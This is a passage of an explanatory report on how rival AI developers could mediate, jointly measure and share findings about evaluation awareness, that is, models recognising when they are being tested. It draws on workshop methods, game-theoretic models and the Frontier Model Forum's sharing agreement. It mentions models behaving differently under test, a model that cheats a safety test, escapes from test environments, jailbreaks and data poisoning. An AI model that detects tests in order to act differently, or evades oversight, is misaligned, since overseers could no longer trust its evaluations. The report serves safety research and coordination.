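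### Meeting again with the same people

A single workshop can produce a good plan that nobody follows up. Harold Saunders, a former US assistant secretary of state, developed sustained dialogue for relationships that one meeting cannot change. The same people meet repeatedly, and in Saunders (2001), in *The Virtue of Sustained Dialogue Among Civilizations*, he describes five stages:

1. The adversaries decide whether to talk at all.
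2. They pour out their grievances while the moderators map the problems and relationships behind them. The stage ends when the group agrees on what it really needs to focus on.
3. They examine that problem together and settle on a direction.
4. They plan a sequence of steps.
5. They put the plan into the hands of people outside the room who can carry it out.

Saunders gives four questions for the fourth stage. What are the main obstacles to moving in the chosen direction? What steps could overcome them? Who could take those steps? In what order should they come, so that each builds on the one before? These are close to Kelman's last two steps, but the question about order is a useful addition. For example, if A can't get computing time until B has committed to the test, B's commitment has to come first.

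Questions left over from one meeting can form the agenda for the next, and groups keep roughly the same participants and moderators, according to the Sustained Dialogue Institute's *A Guide for Thinking through Conversations with tools from Sustained Dialogue* (2024). With this continuity, A, B and C would not have to explain the difference between a probe and a written mention at every meeting, and they would learn whether the others had done what they said they would.

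The main drawback is that the process is slow. Participants in Saunders's dialogue on the civil war in Tajikistan spent three meetings of three days each on their grievances before choosing a problem. A, B and C have fewer grievances and could probably skip most of that, but a group that meets every few months may still be discussing a model that its developer has already replaced. According to a summary of Saunders (2009), in *Dialogue as a Process for Transforming Relationships*, sustained dialogue achieves only limited results in the short term. AI researchers also change employers, sometimes joining a rival that is taking part in the same dialogue.

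### When the disagreement is about facts

Joint fact-finding is meant for disputes that better relationships won't resolve, such as whose measurement A and B should believe. If each side commissions its own experts, each can dismiss the other's findings. In joint fact-finding, the parties agree on the question, the experts and the method before anyone has results, then interpret the results together. A party that accepted the method in advance will find it harder to reject an answer it dislikes.

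Agreeing on the criteria before seeing the results matters for evaluation awareness because there are many reasonable ways to measure it. If A sees the results first, it can find a reason to prefer its own probe. If A, B and C agree beforehand that a gap of less than 0.05 in AUROC counts as no difference (an invented threshold), A can't later claim that its probe won by 0.02.

Agreeing on the question can take longer than expected. *Facilitating Technical Workshops*, from the Consensus Building Institute, a mediation non-profit, warns that planning groups rehash issues and return to earlier ideas, but it calls the planning critical. It recommends involving the policymakers who will receive the data and the people who will later judge whether the work was legitimate. At A, the policymaker's role belongs to whoever decides on releases. The researchers should find out whether that person would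 ignore an AUROC score before they spend a month producing one.

Joint fact-finding has a narrower use than the workshop. It could show whether a model recognises when it is being tested, but not how much of this A should tolerate before a release, because that depends on how much risk A is willing to take.

### Advice written for AI meetings

Guidance by Guest and colleagues, published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, applies some of this to AI safety. It recommends choosing participants who take a realistic view of the problem, follow the rules of the dialogue, look beyond official positions and are well connected to the groups the organisers want to influence. For A, B and C, the last criterion might favour a mid-level researcher whom the release team trusts over a famous one it seldom consults.

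When the whole group is deadlocked, Guest and colleagues suggest passing the question to a working group. A smaller group can often talk more easily, and the organisers can choose people who have the right expertise or who get on well. They cite Jones's example of submariners from India and Pakistan, whose shared experience might let them make progress where a wider group could not. The people who build probes at A and B may have a similar advantage over their managers.

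They also adapt Kelman and Cohen's three kinds of facilitator input. A theoretical input introduces a concept or finding, such as that a probe and a count of written mentions can give conflicting results for the same model. A content observation clarifies what people have said, as in "A means that the model can tell the difference, and B means that it says so." A process observation is about how the meeting is going, like Jones's remark about the two groups' politics. The first two require a facilitator who understands the subject.

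The guidance has limits as a model for developers. Guest and colleagues had in mind dialogues between people from US and Chinese institutions, and drew on Cold War scientists' meetings, handbooks on violent conflict and their own reasoning. They say they have limited experience with safety dialogues. They also suggest discouraging technical specifics and concentrating on conceptual issues, to avoid spreading knowledge about how to build more powerful systems. That is sensible for a broad dialogue, but A, B and C cannot design a common measurement without specifics. They would have to decide which details the measurement needs and leave out the rest.

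The 2026 essay by JAMS has the opposite emphasis. It recommends neutral experts at joint technical sessions because only a handful of engineers on each side may understand the decisions that led to an AI incident, and each company tends to describe its own conduct favourably. It also argues that a neutral can translate between disciplines that use the same words differently. This fairly describes what A and B need, but JAMS sells mediation, and one section of the essay is headed "The Pitch, Stated Plainly". The essay concedes that mediation cannot replace investigation, reporting or the rights of third parties who did not take part. If A's model cheated a safety test and then caused harm outside the company, A would still have a duty to report it, even after a private session with B and C.

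The essay doesn't explain who would choose the experts or what happens if they disagree. The parties could choose the experts together, as they do in joint fact-finding.

### An illustrative two-day agenda

The agenda below is an invented example for developers A, B and C. It combines Kelman's order of discussion with a small joint fact-finding exercise. Each developer sends two researchers. A facilitator runs the discussion, and a university researcher with no ties to the three companies acts as technical adviser.

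Two weeks before the session, the facilitator gives all three teams the name of an openly available model and the same 400 prompts, half from tests and half from real use. Each team tries its own method on that model with those prompts, so the teams can compare methods in detail without revealing results from unreleased models.

| Session | Input | Task | Written product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 9:00. Terms and limits | Notes from the separate preparatory meetings, with each team's permission | Agree on ground rules; separate recognising a test from behaving differently because of it | One page of rules and definitions |
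| Day 1, 11:00. Needs and fears | Each team's answers to two questions: which decision depends on this, and what could go wrong if you take part? | Restate another team's concerns until it accepts the wording | A list of concerns, approved by all three |
| Day 1, 13:30. One model, three methods | Each team's results on the open model | Find where the results disagree and suggest explanations | A table of disagreements, each with a test that could explain it |
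| Day 1, 16:00. Choosing the question | The table of disagreements | Pick questions that need results from all three developers | At most two research questions |
| Day 2, 9:00. Options | The research questions and the list of concerns | Draft ways to answer them, in two groups that mix the companies | Two draft protocols, a page each |
| Day 2, 11:00. One protocol | Both drafts, with the adviser's comments | Check each draft against the concerns and combine the best parts | A protocol covering prompts, scoring and what would count as a difference |
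| Day 2, 13:30. Constraints at home | Each team's list of the people who must approve the work | Explain likely objections and ask the others for help with them | A list of approvals and obstacles for each company |
| Day 2, 15:30. Next steps | The protocol and the list of obstacles | Answer Saunders's four questions | A plan with names, dates and the next meeting |

The developers would learn most about each other's methods on the afternoon of the first day. Suppose that A's probe separates test prompts from real ones in the open model with an AUROC of 0.85, while B finds that only 6 of the 200 answers to test prompts mention testing. A's researchers think the model recognises tests but rarely mentions this in its answers. B's researchers suspect that the probe is only responding to test prompts being tidier. The facilitator's job is to have both explanations written down and ask what result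 would distinguish them.

The teams could rewrite the test prompts in the messier style of real users, without changing their content, and run A's probe again. If its score falls to about 0.5, B was probably right about tidiness. If it stays near 0.85, tidiness is a poor explanation, though the probe might still be responding to some other superficial feature. The teams should write down how they would interpret each result before they run the check. They might be able to run it that evening, because the model is public and there are only 200 prompts.

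By the end of the second day, A, B and C would have a protocol and a plan, but no results from their own new models. Each would run the protocol at home after getting the approvals on its list. This is a modest outcome, and two days may still be too few to reach it. In the workshop that Kaufman describes, participants reached their own conflicts only in the last two days, after several days of building trust and learning methods. A, B and C share a profession and have a narrower question, but they depend heavily on the preparatory meetings. If a team arrives without having run its method on the open model, the participants will have little to work with on the first afternoon.

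### Where a session can fail

If B's researchers agree to the protocol and B's management then refuses them the computing time, A and C may conclude that B never meant to take part. Guest and colleagues advise organisers to ensure participants understand the limits of each other's influence, so that a later refusal does less damage to trust. That protects the relationship but doesn't get the test run. It would help more if a manager at each company wrote down beforehand what its researchers could agree to on the spot, such as two weeks of one person's time. The convener should also ask that manager what they would do differently depending on the results. Rouhana notes that most practitioners describe the wider goals of their workshops only vaguely, if at all, and a convener can easily do the same with a company by inviting good researchers and hoping that something follows.

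A meeting of competitors raises questions about competition law and trade secrets, so a company would be unwise to leave its lawyers out. But if a lawyer has to clear every sentence, the researchers will read out prepared positions, which is what Burton was trying to prevent. B learns nothing from hearing that A takes evaluation awareness seriously. The lawyers could instead agree on a list of excluded topics during the preparatory meetings, then attend the session and interrupt only when the discussion reaches one of them. If the list excludes all discussion of training, however, the group can't examine when in training a model begins to recognise tests. The convener should find this out before participants arrange travel.

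A facilitator who is good with people may still fail to follow the technical argument. When A reports a strong signal and B almost none, a facilitator used to political talks might treat these results as two positions and look for a compromise, even though there is no midpoint between a probe's AUROC and a count of sentences. Burton relied on a panel rather than one person, and a technical adviser can fill part of that role for A, B and C. An adviser who has published their own method may steer the group towards it, so they should disclose it at the start, much as Guest and colleagues advise facilitators to be open about their motives. Before the session, the convener can ask the facilitator to explain each team's method back to that team. If A's researchers don't recognise the description of their own probe, the convener still has time to find help.

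## Why developers hold back what they know about their systems

A facilitator can keep developers A, B and C on the subject, but each decides what to share, and each has reasons to withhold its most useful findings. The evidence about those reasons is mostly theoretical and comes from small mathematical models in economics and political science, few of which are about AI. The main observational evidence comes from interviews with managers of American steel firms in the 1980s.

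### Three kinds of private knowledge

A developer may have private knowledge about what its system can do, how it made the system, or where the safeguards fail. The harm from disclosing this knowledge depends on who ends up with it.

| Private knowledge | What a rival could do with it | What a regulator could do with it | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system can do, such as an unreleased model's test scores | Work out who is ahead, then speed up or move a release date | Decide whether a rule covers the model, or ask for more tests | Choose which model is worth stealing or misusing |
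| How the developer made it, including data, training steps and failed attempts | Reproduce the result more cheaply and skip the dead ends | Check whether the developer used data lawfully and followed its own safety procedures | Very little without a large computing budget, though a state might have one |
| Where its safeguards fail | Look for the same weakness in its own model, or warn customers off | Order a fix, delay a release or open an investigation | Use the weakness immediately, until someone fixes it |

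These secrets also last for different lengths of time. A capability stops being private soon after release, when anyone with access can test the model. A training method can stay private for years, unless the people who know it change jobs. A safeguard failure remains dangerous until the developer fixes it, or longer if other developers' models have the same flaw.

Safeguard failures are probably the best subject for rival developers to discuss privately, and the worst to publish early. A developer that learns of a competitor's failure would mainly use the information to check its own systems for the same problem, which does the competitor little harm. The competitor faces a larger danger if the details reach an attacker, or if a regulator hears of the failure before it has a fix. Training methods are riskier to share with a rival than to expose to attackers, because a rival could do a great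 deal with them and most attackers could do little.

A single finding can contain all three kinds. If A tells B how well its newest model recognises when it is being tested, and when in training that ability appeared, the score hints at the model's capability and the timing suggests how A trained it. The finding also means that A's safety tests may be misleading, which a regulator would want to know before the next release. If A's lawyers object to disclosing any one of these, its researchers may share nothing.

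### How much the next round has to matter

Suppose developers A and B meet every three months, each with one new finding that it can share or withhold. A developer that shares its finding loses 2, from reduced advantage and the risk of a leak, and the other gains 5. (The numbers are invented.) In any single round, A does better by withholding, because it avoids that loss and gets the same from B either way. But if B discovers that A has withheld something, the exchange ends for good.

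Let *d* be the weight that A puts on the next round compared with the present one, and let *q* be the chance that B discovers a withheld finding. If both always share, each gains 5 − 2 = 3 in every round. From the next round onwards, that is worth 3*d* + 3*d*² + 3*d*³ and so on, which adds up to 3*d* / (1 − *d*). Withholding once saves A 2 now, but with probability *q* it loses A that whole sum. Sharing therefore pays when

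*q* × 3*d* / (1 − *d*) ≥ 2,

which is the same as

3*dq* ≥ 2(1 − *d*).

If B always discovers withholding, *q* is 1 and the condition becomes 3*d* ≥ 2 − 2*d*, so *d* must be at least 0.4, meaning the next round must be worth at least 40% as much as the present one. If B discovers withholding a quarter of the time, the condition is 0.75*d* ≥ 2 − 2*d*, and the threshold rises to about 0.73. If B discovers it one time in ten, the threshold is about 0.87. The thresholds are the same for a plan to withhold in every round until caught.

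The weight *d* reflects both impatience and the risk that the exchange will end. Suppose A values a finding next quarter at 95% of one today, but sees a 30% chance that something will end the exchange before then, such as a lawsuit, a change of leadership or a falling-out over customers. Its *d* is 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67. At that weight, A would share if B were sure to discover withholding, but would withhold if B had only a one-in-four chance of discovering it.

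The thresholds also depend on the kind of knowledge. If a finding reveals part of a training method and the sharer loses 4 instead of 2 by disclosing it, the thresholds rise to 0.8 and 0.94. If the sharer loses more than 5, the loss exceeds the other side's gain, and no amount of patience makes the exchange worthwhile.

Repetition mostly affects trust, one of Askell and colleagues' five conditions. The calculation assumes that both sides have equally valuable findings to offer. A developer that is well ahead may expect findings worth less than 5 in return, and will then need a higher *d* or a better chance of discovery before sharing.

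### What a neutral who can check would change

B is unlikely to discover everything A withheld. It can test A's model after release and notice that an earlier capability figure was wrong. Outside testers may find a safeguard failure that A never mentioned. But B will probably never learn what A knew about its own training unless someone who worked on it changes employer. An omission is also harder to detect than a false statement, because A may have had nothing to report that quarter.

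Late discovery also deters withholding less. If B always finds out, but one round late, A can withhold twice before the exchange ends, and the threshold rises from 0.4 to about 0.63.

A neutral who can check claims raises *q*, the chance of discovery. If *q* rises from a quarter to three-quarters, the threshold falls from 0.73 to 0.47, and a developer with a *d* of 0.67 now does better by sharing. But the neutral would need to see what A measured, as well as what A chose to submit. Technical methods that confirm a figure without exposing the data behind it work only on figures that have been submitted.

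Checking can also do harm. Suppose there is a 10% chance in each round that a false alarm ends an honest exchange. If the chance of discovery is three-quarters, the threshold rises from 0.47 to 0.53. If it is only a quarter, the threshold reaches 0.89, above the 0.73 that A and B began with, so an inaccurate checker could be worse than none. The neutral is also one more person who might leak. If that fear raises the loss from sharing from 2 to 2.5, the threshold with a checker and no false alarms is 0.57, still well below 0.73.

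### Steel firms that helped their rivals

A similar exchange took place among American steel minimills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces. For *Cooperation Between Rivals*, von Hippel (1988) interviewed managers at eleven firms, and ten said they routinely traded know-how they regarded as proprietary, sometimes with direct competitors. Some trained a competitor's workers free of charge or sent their own staff to help set up unfamiliar equipment. Von Hippel added the eleventh firm, Quanex, because others had named it as an exception, so all ten firms he first chose were traders. He cross-checked who had developed the well-known innovations, but he had to rely on managers' accounts of the trading itself.

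The trading was informal. An engineer with a problem would call someone at another firm. The other engineer would refuse if the answer seemed vital to their own firm, and help if it seemed merely useful and the caller might return the favour. Nobody kept accounts, but firms cared about balance. A manager at Bayou Steel said the exchange "must be reciprocal".

Von Hippel explains this with two quantities. *R* is what a piece of know-how earns a firm even when its trading partner has it too, and Δ*R* is the extra it earns while the partner does not. Each firm earns 2*R* if they trade one piece each, and *R* + Δ*R* if they don't trade. A policy of trading usually pays in the long run if *R* is greater than Δ*R*. If *R* is 5 and Δ*R* is 2, each firm gets 10 when both trade and 7 when neither does. A firm that takes without giving gets 12 and leaves its partner with 5. Compared with not trading,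 each firm gains 3 when both trade, while a firm that only takes gains 5 and its partner loses 2. These are the same payoffs as in the exchange between A and B.

At the minimills, *R* was usually larger because most of the know-how was not vital, and a competent engineer could have rediscovered it with enough time and money. Engineers could also judge a contact's advice as soon as they tried it. Both conditions are less certain for AI developers. A would need a lot of computing time to check B's claim about a stage of training, and some discoveries at the frontier may be hard to repeat.

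Pilot interviews in the aerospace industry revealed an exception that matters more for A, B and C. Engineers traded freely most of the time, stopped when a competition for an important government contract was near, and started again once someone had won. Before a contract there was no time to rediscover anything, so von Hippel suggests that Δ*R* had temporarily grown larger than *R*. For AI developers, the equivalent is a major release. A warning about unreliable tests would be most useful in the weeks before a release, which is also when a developer has most reason to keep it private. A convener would probably do better to hold a session soon after the participants' releases than just before them.

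Quanex stayed out because it thought it had nothing to learn from the minimills and because, it said, secrecy was normal among the specialty steel producers it regarded as its real competitors. A developer that believes it is far ahead could give the same reasons. In pilot interviews, von Hippel found that trading was widespread among makers of waferboard, a wood product, but rare or absent among powdered-metal fabricators, so the steel result isn't a general rule even in manufacturing.

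He also suggests that rivals can benefit from sharing information about safety hazards, such as the dangers of dioxin in the chemical industry. This fits joint safety research well, but he offers it as a possibility and doesn't document a case.

### Honesty without a threat

Rivals can have reasons to be honest besides fear of discovery. Economists have also modelled a conversation between two competing firms in which a lie is discovered only after the talking ends, too late to punish. The firms take turns. One describes an idea, and the other may be able to improve on it and share the improvement. If the second firm could have come up with its own idea without the first firm's help, the first does better by misleading it, and honest conversation breaks down. But if the second firm needs a true account to build on, the first loses the next improvement by lying.

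The firms can then keep talking honestly as long as *p* × *b* is at least *t*, where *p* is the chance that the listener can improve on an idea, *b* is the value of each new idea compared with the one before it, and *t* is the share of customers the firms compete for. If *p* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.95, the firms can be honest as long as they compete for no more than 47.5% of their customers. If they compete for 80% and *b* stays the same, *p* has to be at least about 0.84.

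A shares in this conversation because it wants B's answer, so no checker is necessary, whereas in the quarterly exchange it shares because it might get caught if it doesn't. This is a good reason to have the researchers work on each other's results during a session. If A describes its probe accurately, B may suggest a better set of prompts for A to use, but if A exaggerates the probe's signal, B's suggestion will probably be useless. A has no such reason to be accurate at a meeting where each company presents finished slides.

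The same theory implies that a third developer, C, may be left out. Once A and B have finished talking, B can start a conversation with C only by giving away everything the first conversation produced. With *p* at 0.5, *b* at 0.95 and each pair of neighbouring firms competing for a tenth of customers, B would share the accumulated ideas if there were six or fewer, but keep them to itself if there were seven or more. The more A and B achieve together, the less reason they have to bring C in. A convener can reduce this problem by inviting all three at the start.

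The theory's assumptions only partly fit frontier developers. It assumes that each idea lowers a firm's production costs and that firms sell identical products. AI developers' products differ somewhat, and the developers probably compete for far more than a tenth of their customers, which would rule out many conversations about training. But a finding about evaluation awareness may do little for sales, and if so, competition for customers is a weaker reason to hide it.

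### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the knowledge gained from disclosure can leave everyone less safe. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for all. Enmity between teams ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success would be as bad for it as a disaster.

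With two teams, full enmity and a maximum capability of 2, the formulas give three quite different risks:

- If no team knows any capability, even its own, the chance of disaster is zero.
- If each team knows only its own, it is 33%.
- If both teams know both, it is 42%.

The last two figures combine cases where public knowledge raises the risk with cases where it lowers it. Suppose A's capability is 1.6 and B's is 1.5. If A knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20%. If both capabilities are public, A knows that B is close behind and limits its safety level to the size of its lead, 0.1, which raises the chance of disaster to 90%. If A's capability is instead 1.8 and B's is 0.4, public knowledge shows A that it is far ahead, so it takes full precautions, whereas it would have run a 10% risk knowing only its own capability. Under these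 settings, close races raise the risk enough to make public knowledge worse on average.

With less enmity, public knowledge can become less risky than private knowledge. If enmity is 0.5 and the maximum capability is only 0.4, so that cutting corners matters more than ability, the risk is about 73% with public knowledge and 82% with private knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend secrecy for some races and more sharing for others.

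They also assume that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They consider two states competing for a dangerous military technology, such as a powerful AI system, and introduce a number *m* for how decisive a lead is. The chance that state 1 wins is

*e*^(*m* × *k*₁) / (*e*^(*m* × *k*₁) + *e*^(*m* × *k*₂)),

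where *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718… and *k* is a state's score. When *m* is 5, a lead of 0.1 wins about 62% of the time. When *m* is 50, it wins 99% of the time. The earlier model is the limit as *m* grows without end.

Luck makes cutting corners less attractive, because a small gain in speed no longer guarantees victory. Rivals who know they are close respond by taking many more precautions, while those who can't see each other's capability respond more slowly. In an example plotted by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capability is more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is above about 6 and safer when it is below. They conclude that openness helps early in a race or in a new field, when progress is hard to predict, while secrecy may be safer near the finish.

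The Cold War illustrates, but doesn't test, the theory that revealing capabilities can either slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s the United States thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and hurried to catch up. By 1961 it had built 40, and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. If the Soviet Union had credibly revealed its true numbers, it might have prevented a dangerous race. The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, had the opposite effect. It publicly proved that a close rival had succeeded, which made the United States speed up.

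How well either model fits AI developers is debatable. Both assume a single race with one winner, whereas developers release model after model and several can succeed at once. Both also fix capability from the start and rule out agreements between teams. *The IAEA Solution*, a related model, allows agreements in which a laggard promises not to pursue one kind of technology if the leader shares other discoveries. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, and find that safety falls further when the loser can too. That case is probably closer to reality, as the escapes from test environments in 2026 suggest. Nobody has measured *m* for AI, so the theory can't settle whether developers should know more about each other's capabilities.

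It does suggest being careful about what a session reveals. Both models concern knowledge of capabilities, and neither allows for a team learning an easier way to be safe. Suppose that A, B and C developed a test that halved how much precautions slow a team down. In Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, this has the same effect as doubling the maximum capability. With two teams, full enmity and a maximum of 2, the risk would fall from 33% to 8% if capabilities stayed private. If the session accidentally made them public, the risk would still fall to 23%. So a useful safety method can be worth some loss of secrecy, but it is better to share the method without the scores, because A's AUROC for an unreleased model may give B a better idea of how close the race is.

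### What a mediator adds when nobody has to tell the truth

Sharing is more attractive when a neutral mediator can check what a developer has withheld. Otherwise the mediator has to rely on what the developers say, and they have the same reasons to lie to a mediator as to each other.

Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, illustrate the problem with two countries bargaining over something worth 1. Country 1 would win a war 40% of the time. War would reduce country 1's payoff by 0.1 and country 2's by either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability, and only country 2 knows which. Country 1 can demand 0.5, which country 2 will always accept, or 0.9, which country 2 will accept only if its loss from war would be 0.5. If country 2 refuses, they fight, and country 1 expects 0.3. Demanding 0.9 gives country 1 an average of 0.6, so it makes that demand, and half the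 time there is a war.

Talking first doesn't help. If country 2 could get the softer demand by claiming that it would lose little by fighting, it would claim this whether or not it was true. It has the same reason to lie to a mediator if it expects the mediator to pass on what it admits. It can be honest with a mediator it expects to keep quiet, but then country 1 learns nothing. Fey and Ramsay prove that in a broad class of such disputes, a mediator with no information of their own can achieve exactly what the two sides could have achieved by talking directly. This is true whatever the mediator wants and however many private meetings the mediator holds.

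Their reanalysis of data on interstate disputes supports the theory. They separated mediators who only carried information from those who did more, and found that carrying information without an independent source had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended. In the example, a mediator who could observe country 2's true cost and had no preference between war and peace could always prevent the war.

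Fey and Ramsay assume that either side can walk away and take what it would have had without an agreement, which fits A, B and C well. They also assume a direct conflict of interest, which fits only part of a session, and they say that mediators can achieve more in some situations where the parties have something to coordinate. Choosing a common test for evaluation awareness is largely coordination, since all three gain from using the same one, but deciding who should delay a release is more of a direct conflict. If B says that a month's delay would ruin it, a mediator with no access to B's accounts can't make that claim any more believable to A.

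*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Its mediator also can't enforce anything, but can do as well as an arbitrator who can, by making recommendations that don't reveal to a strong side that its opponent is weak. Fey and Ramsay attribute the difference to what a side hides. In their own theory it hides its costs of fighting, while in the version of the *Mediation and Peace* theory they discuss, it hides how likely it is to win, which directly affects what the opponent can expect from a fight.

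An invented example shows why concealment can help. Two sides are dividing 100, and a fight would destroy 20 of it. A strong side expects to get 72 from fighting a weak side and 40 from fighting another strong side. If it knew its opponent was weak, it would reject an even split of 50. But suppose the mediator recommends an even split to every pair of strong sides and to some of the unequal pairs. A strong side that receives this recommendation will accept it as long as it thinks its opponent is at least 69% likely to be strong too, because it then expects no more than 50 from a fight.

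Mediation depends on private reports to the mediator. Hörner and colleagues find that simple forms of direct talk can't do as well because they leave no room for confidentiality. In the 2010 version of their paper, they found that mediation worked better than direct talk when the conflict was intense or when the sides had a lot of private information.

A and B might be in a similar position. Suppose A would leave a joint project if it knew that B's measurements were poor, but would stay if they were probably good. A mediator who had heard from both could recommend going ahead without saying how good the measurements were. B could then tell the mediator the truth about them without causing A to leave. But A would see the measurements once the work began, whereas the two sides in the example need never find out how strong the other was. The method therefore seems better suited to a one-off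 settlement than to ongoing joint research.

All of this assumes that each side knows what an agreement is worth to it. Company A may not know how much B's data could help with its own test until it has tried to design the test alone. *Shuttle Diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024) describes a mediator who goes back and forth between the parties, helping each to discover gradually and in private what a settlement is worth to it. The paper shows that this always allows an efficient final settlement, which a static procedure can't guarantee. This is a reason to hold several separate meetings with A, B and C before a session, even if the mediator never carries figures from one company to another.

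## Rules for sharing information without giving away secrets

Separate meetings with A, B and C help only if each developer knows beforehand what the facilitator may repeat, and everyone at the joint session needs to know this too. Six kinds of rule are available, ranging from a promise not to say who spoke, which is the weakest, to a calculation on data that nobody can read, which is the strongest. Most of the direct evidence on how AI developers use such rules comes from an industry body and outside evaluators describing their own arrangements. The analysis of how each rule can leak information rests largely on reasoning and some arithmetic.

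Suppose A wants to protect the finding that its unreleased model distinguishes test conversations from real ones with an AUROC of 0.88, and that this score jumped at a particular stage of training.

### Promises about what people repeat

The Chatham House Rule lets participants repeat what they heard outside the room, but not reveal who said it. If A describes its finding under this rule, B's researchers can look for a similar jump in their own training and tell colleagues that some developer has seen one. In a small group, even the speaker's identity is easy to guess. If outsiders hear that a developer found the jump with a probe, anyone who knows that A uses probes can work out that it was A. The rule is also only a convention, and someone who breaks it mainly risks not being invited back. For these reasons, it suits doubts and opinions better than results.

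A non-disclosure agreement is a contract that forbids those who sign it to share the content itself with anyone who hasn't. Developer A could sue if developer B's staff passed the finding on. But B's researchers still know it, and they may later work for C. Such contracts also usually exempt anything the recipient already knew or discovered independently. If B changes its training six months later, A will struggle to prove where the idea came from, and a lawsuit could expose the secret.

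The contract can also make B reluctant to listen. Suppose B's own team is about to find the same jump. Once B has heard A's account, it can't easily show that it made the discovery independently, so a careful lawyer might tell B's researchers not to attend. Each developer could reduce this problem by writing down what it already knows and sealing the record before the session. Under either kind of promise, competition law still determines whether rivals may exchange the information.

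### Lists of permitted subjects, and the Frontier Model Forum

A list of permitted subjects protects secrets by keeping other subjects from coming up at all. But a secret can still leak if it is connected to a permitted subject. "Evaluation awareness" looks harmless on a list, but a full answer to a question about it could include one developer's training schedule.

The Frontier Model Forum has the best-documented list among frontier developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, partly to build secure ways to share information about AI risks. Amazon and Meta have since joined, but xAI has not. The Forum began cautiously. According to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it first tried out briefings on work members had published, including several of Anthropic's jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and OpenAI's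 reports on malicious users. It made sure the right researchers at the other companies heard about this work. Meanwhile, the members' experts and lawyers spent about a year deciding what else the companies could share and what legal protection they needed.

All the members signed the resulting agreement in March 2025. It is voluntary, and it covers three categories of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model's training data
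- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who might try and how
- capabilities of concern, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

The agreement also restricts how a recipient may use the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses: detecting threats, developing models more safely, preparing for incidents, evaluating models, improving safeguards, doing safety research, writing internal safety policy, monitoring for misuse, and finding weaknesses in the company's own systems. Most of these uses are explicitly restricted to safety or security.

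A's finding would probably qualify, because a model's ability to recognise tests could count as a weakness or a sign of autonomy, although the published categories don't mention evaluation awareness. B could then use the finding to repair its own tests, but could not use the training details to make its model better at programming. This second restriction, on use, is much harder to police, because the same researcher may work on both tasks and can't forget the training details when working on programming. The agreement's text is not public, so outsiders can't tell how members check each other's use or what happens after a breach. Felstead noted in 2025 that very few details of the mechanism were available, though the nine uses provide some of them.

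In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had used the channel to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. According to the report, the Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could have legitimate or harmful uses in biology and cybersecurity. In May the Forum claimed "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Neither account gives the number of exchanges or names a safeguard that changed because of one, so they are better evidence that members shared information than that it made much difference.

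According to press reports, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the Forum in April 2026 to share information about Chinese competitors that copied their models by training on the outputs, a practice called adversarial distillation. OpenAI confirmed its part to reporters, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. One argument for this work is safety. The Forum's director told a House subcommittee in June that distillation can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). But the copying also costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit, according to an estimate the newspaper attributes to US officials. The companies were sharing information to defend themselves against outsiders, which is easier than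 telling a rival that your own model may be fooling its tests.

The Forum also wants private sharing kept apart from official reporting. It warns that companies will share less if using the channel exposes them to a duty to report to a regulator. This separation is reasonable for near misses, which may never meet the legal definition of an incident. It also suits the companies that support the Forum, since they would have to do the reporting. A, B and C could avoid the conflict by agreeing that nothing said in the session removes or delays an existing duty.

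More developers may soon be able to join such exchanges, because the Forum plans to try sharing with frontier companies that are not members. It is also exploring how to share with governments. In September 2026, three of its members were exploring a separate standards body. It would be self-regulatory, modelled on the one that oversees American brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Such a body would raise a new worry for participants, because companies tend to be less open with an organisation that can discipline them.

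### Reports without names

Removing names from a written report hides its source well in aviation, where a pilot is one of many thousands, but less well among the few frontier AI developers. If A, B and C share anonymous reports and B receives one it didn't write, B knows it came from A or C. In a group of six, each recipient starts with five possible sources, and the report's details soon narrow the list. A mention of activations points to a developer that uses probes, and a report that arrives a week before a launch may identify the model.

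The person who removes the names can also remove technical details. "A developer used a probe and saw a jump late in training" could become "a developer has reason to doubt its tests". The second version hardly identifies anyone, but other developers wouldn't know from it where to look for the problem. In a group this small, anonymity is probably much more useful for hiding the source from the public than from the other participants.

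### What an intermediary's answer gives away

Developers can hide much more by using a trusted intermediary, a neutral body that receives confidential data from several rivals and returns only agreed results. Only the intermediary sees all the data, but its staff might leak it, a hacker might steal it, or a court might order the intermediary to hand it over. The intermediary can reduce all three risks by deleting the data once it has the results, but the results themselves can also give secrets away.

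Suppose only two developers, A and B, take part, and each tells an intermediary whether its unreleased model recognises a test. The intermediary reports only whether at least one said yes. B said no because it counts written mentions of testing and found almost none. If the intermediary reports a yes, B can work out that A said yes.

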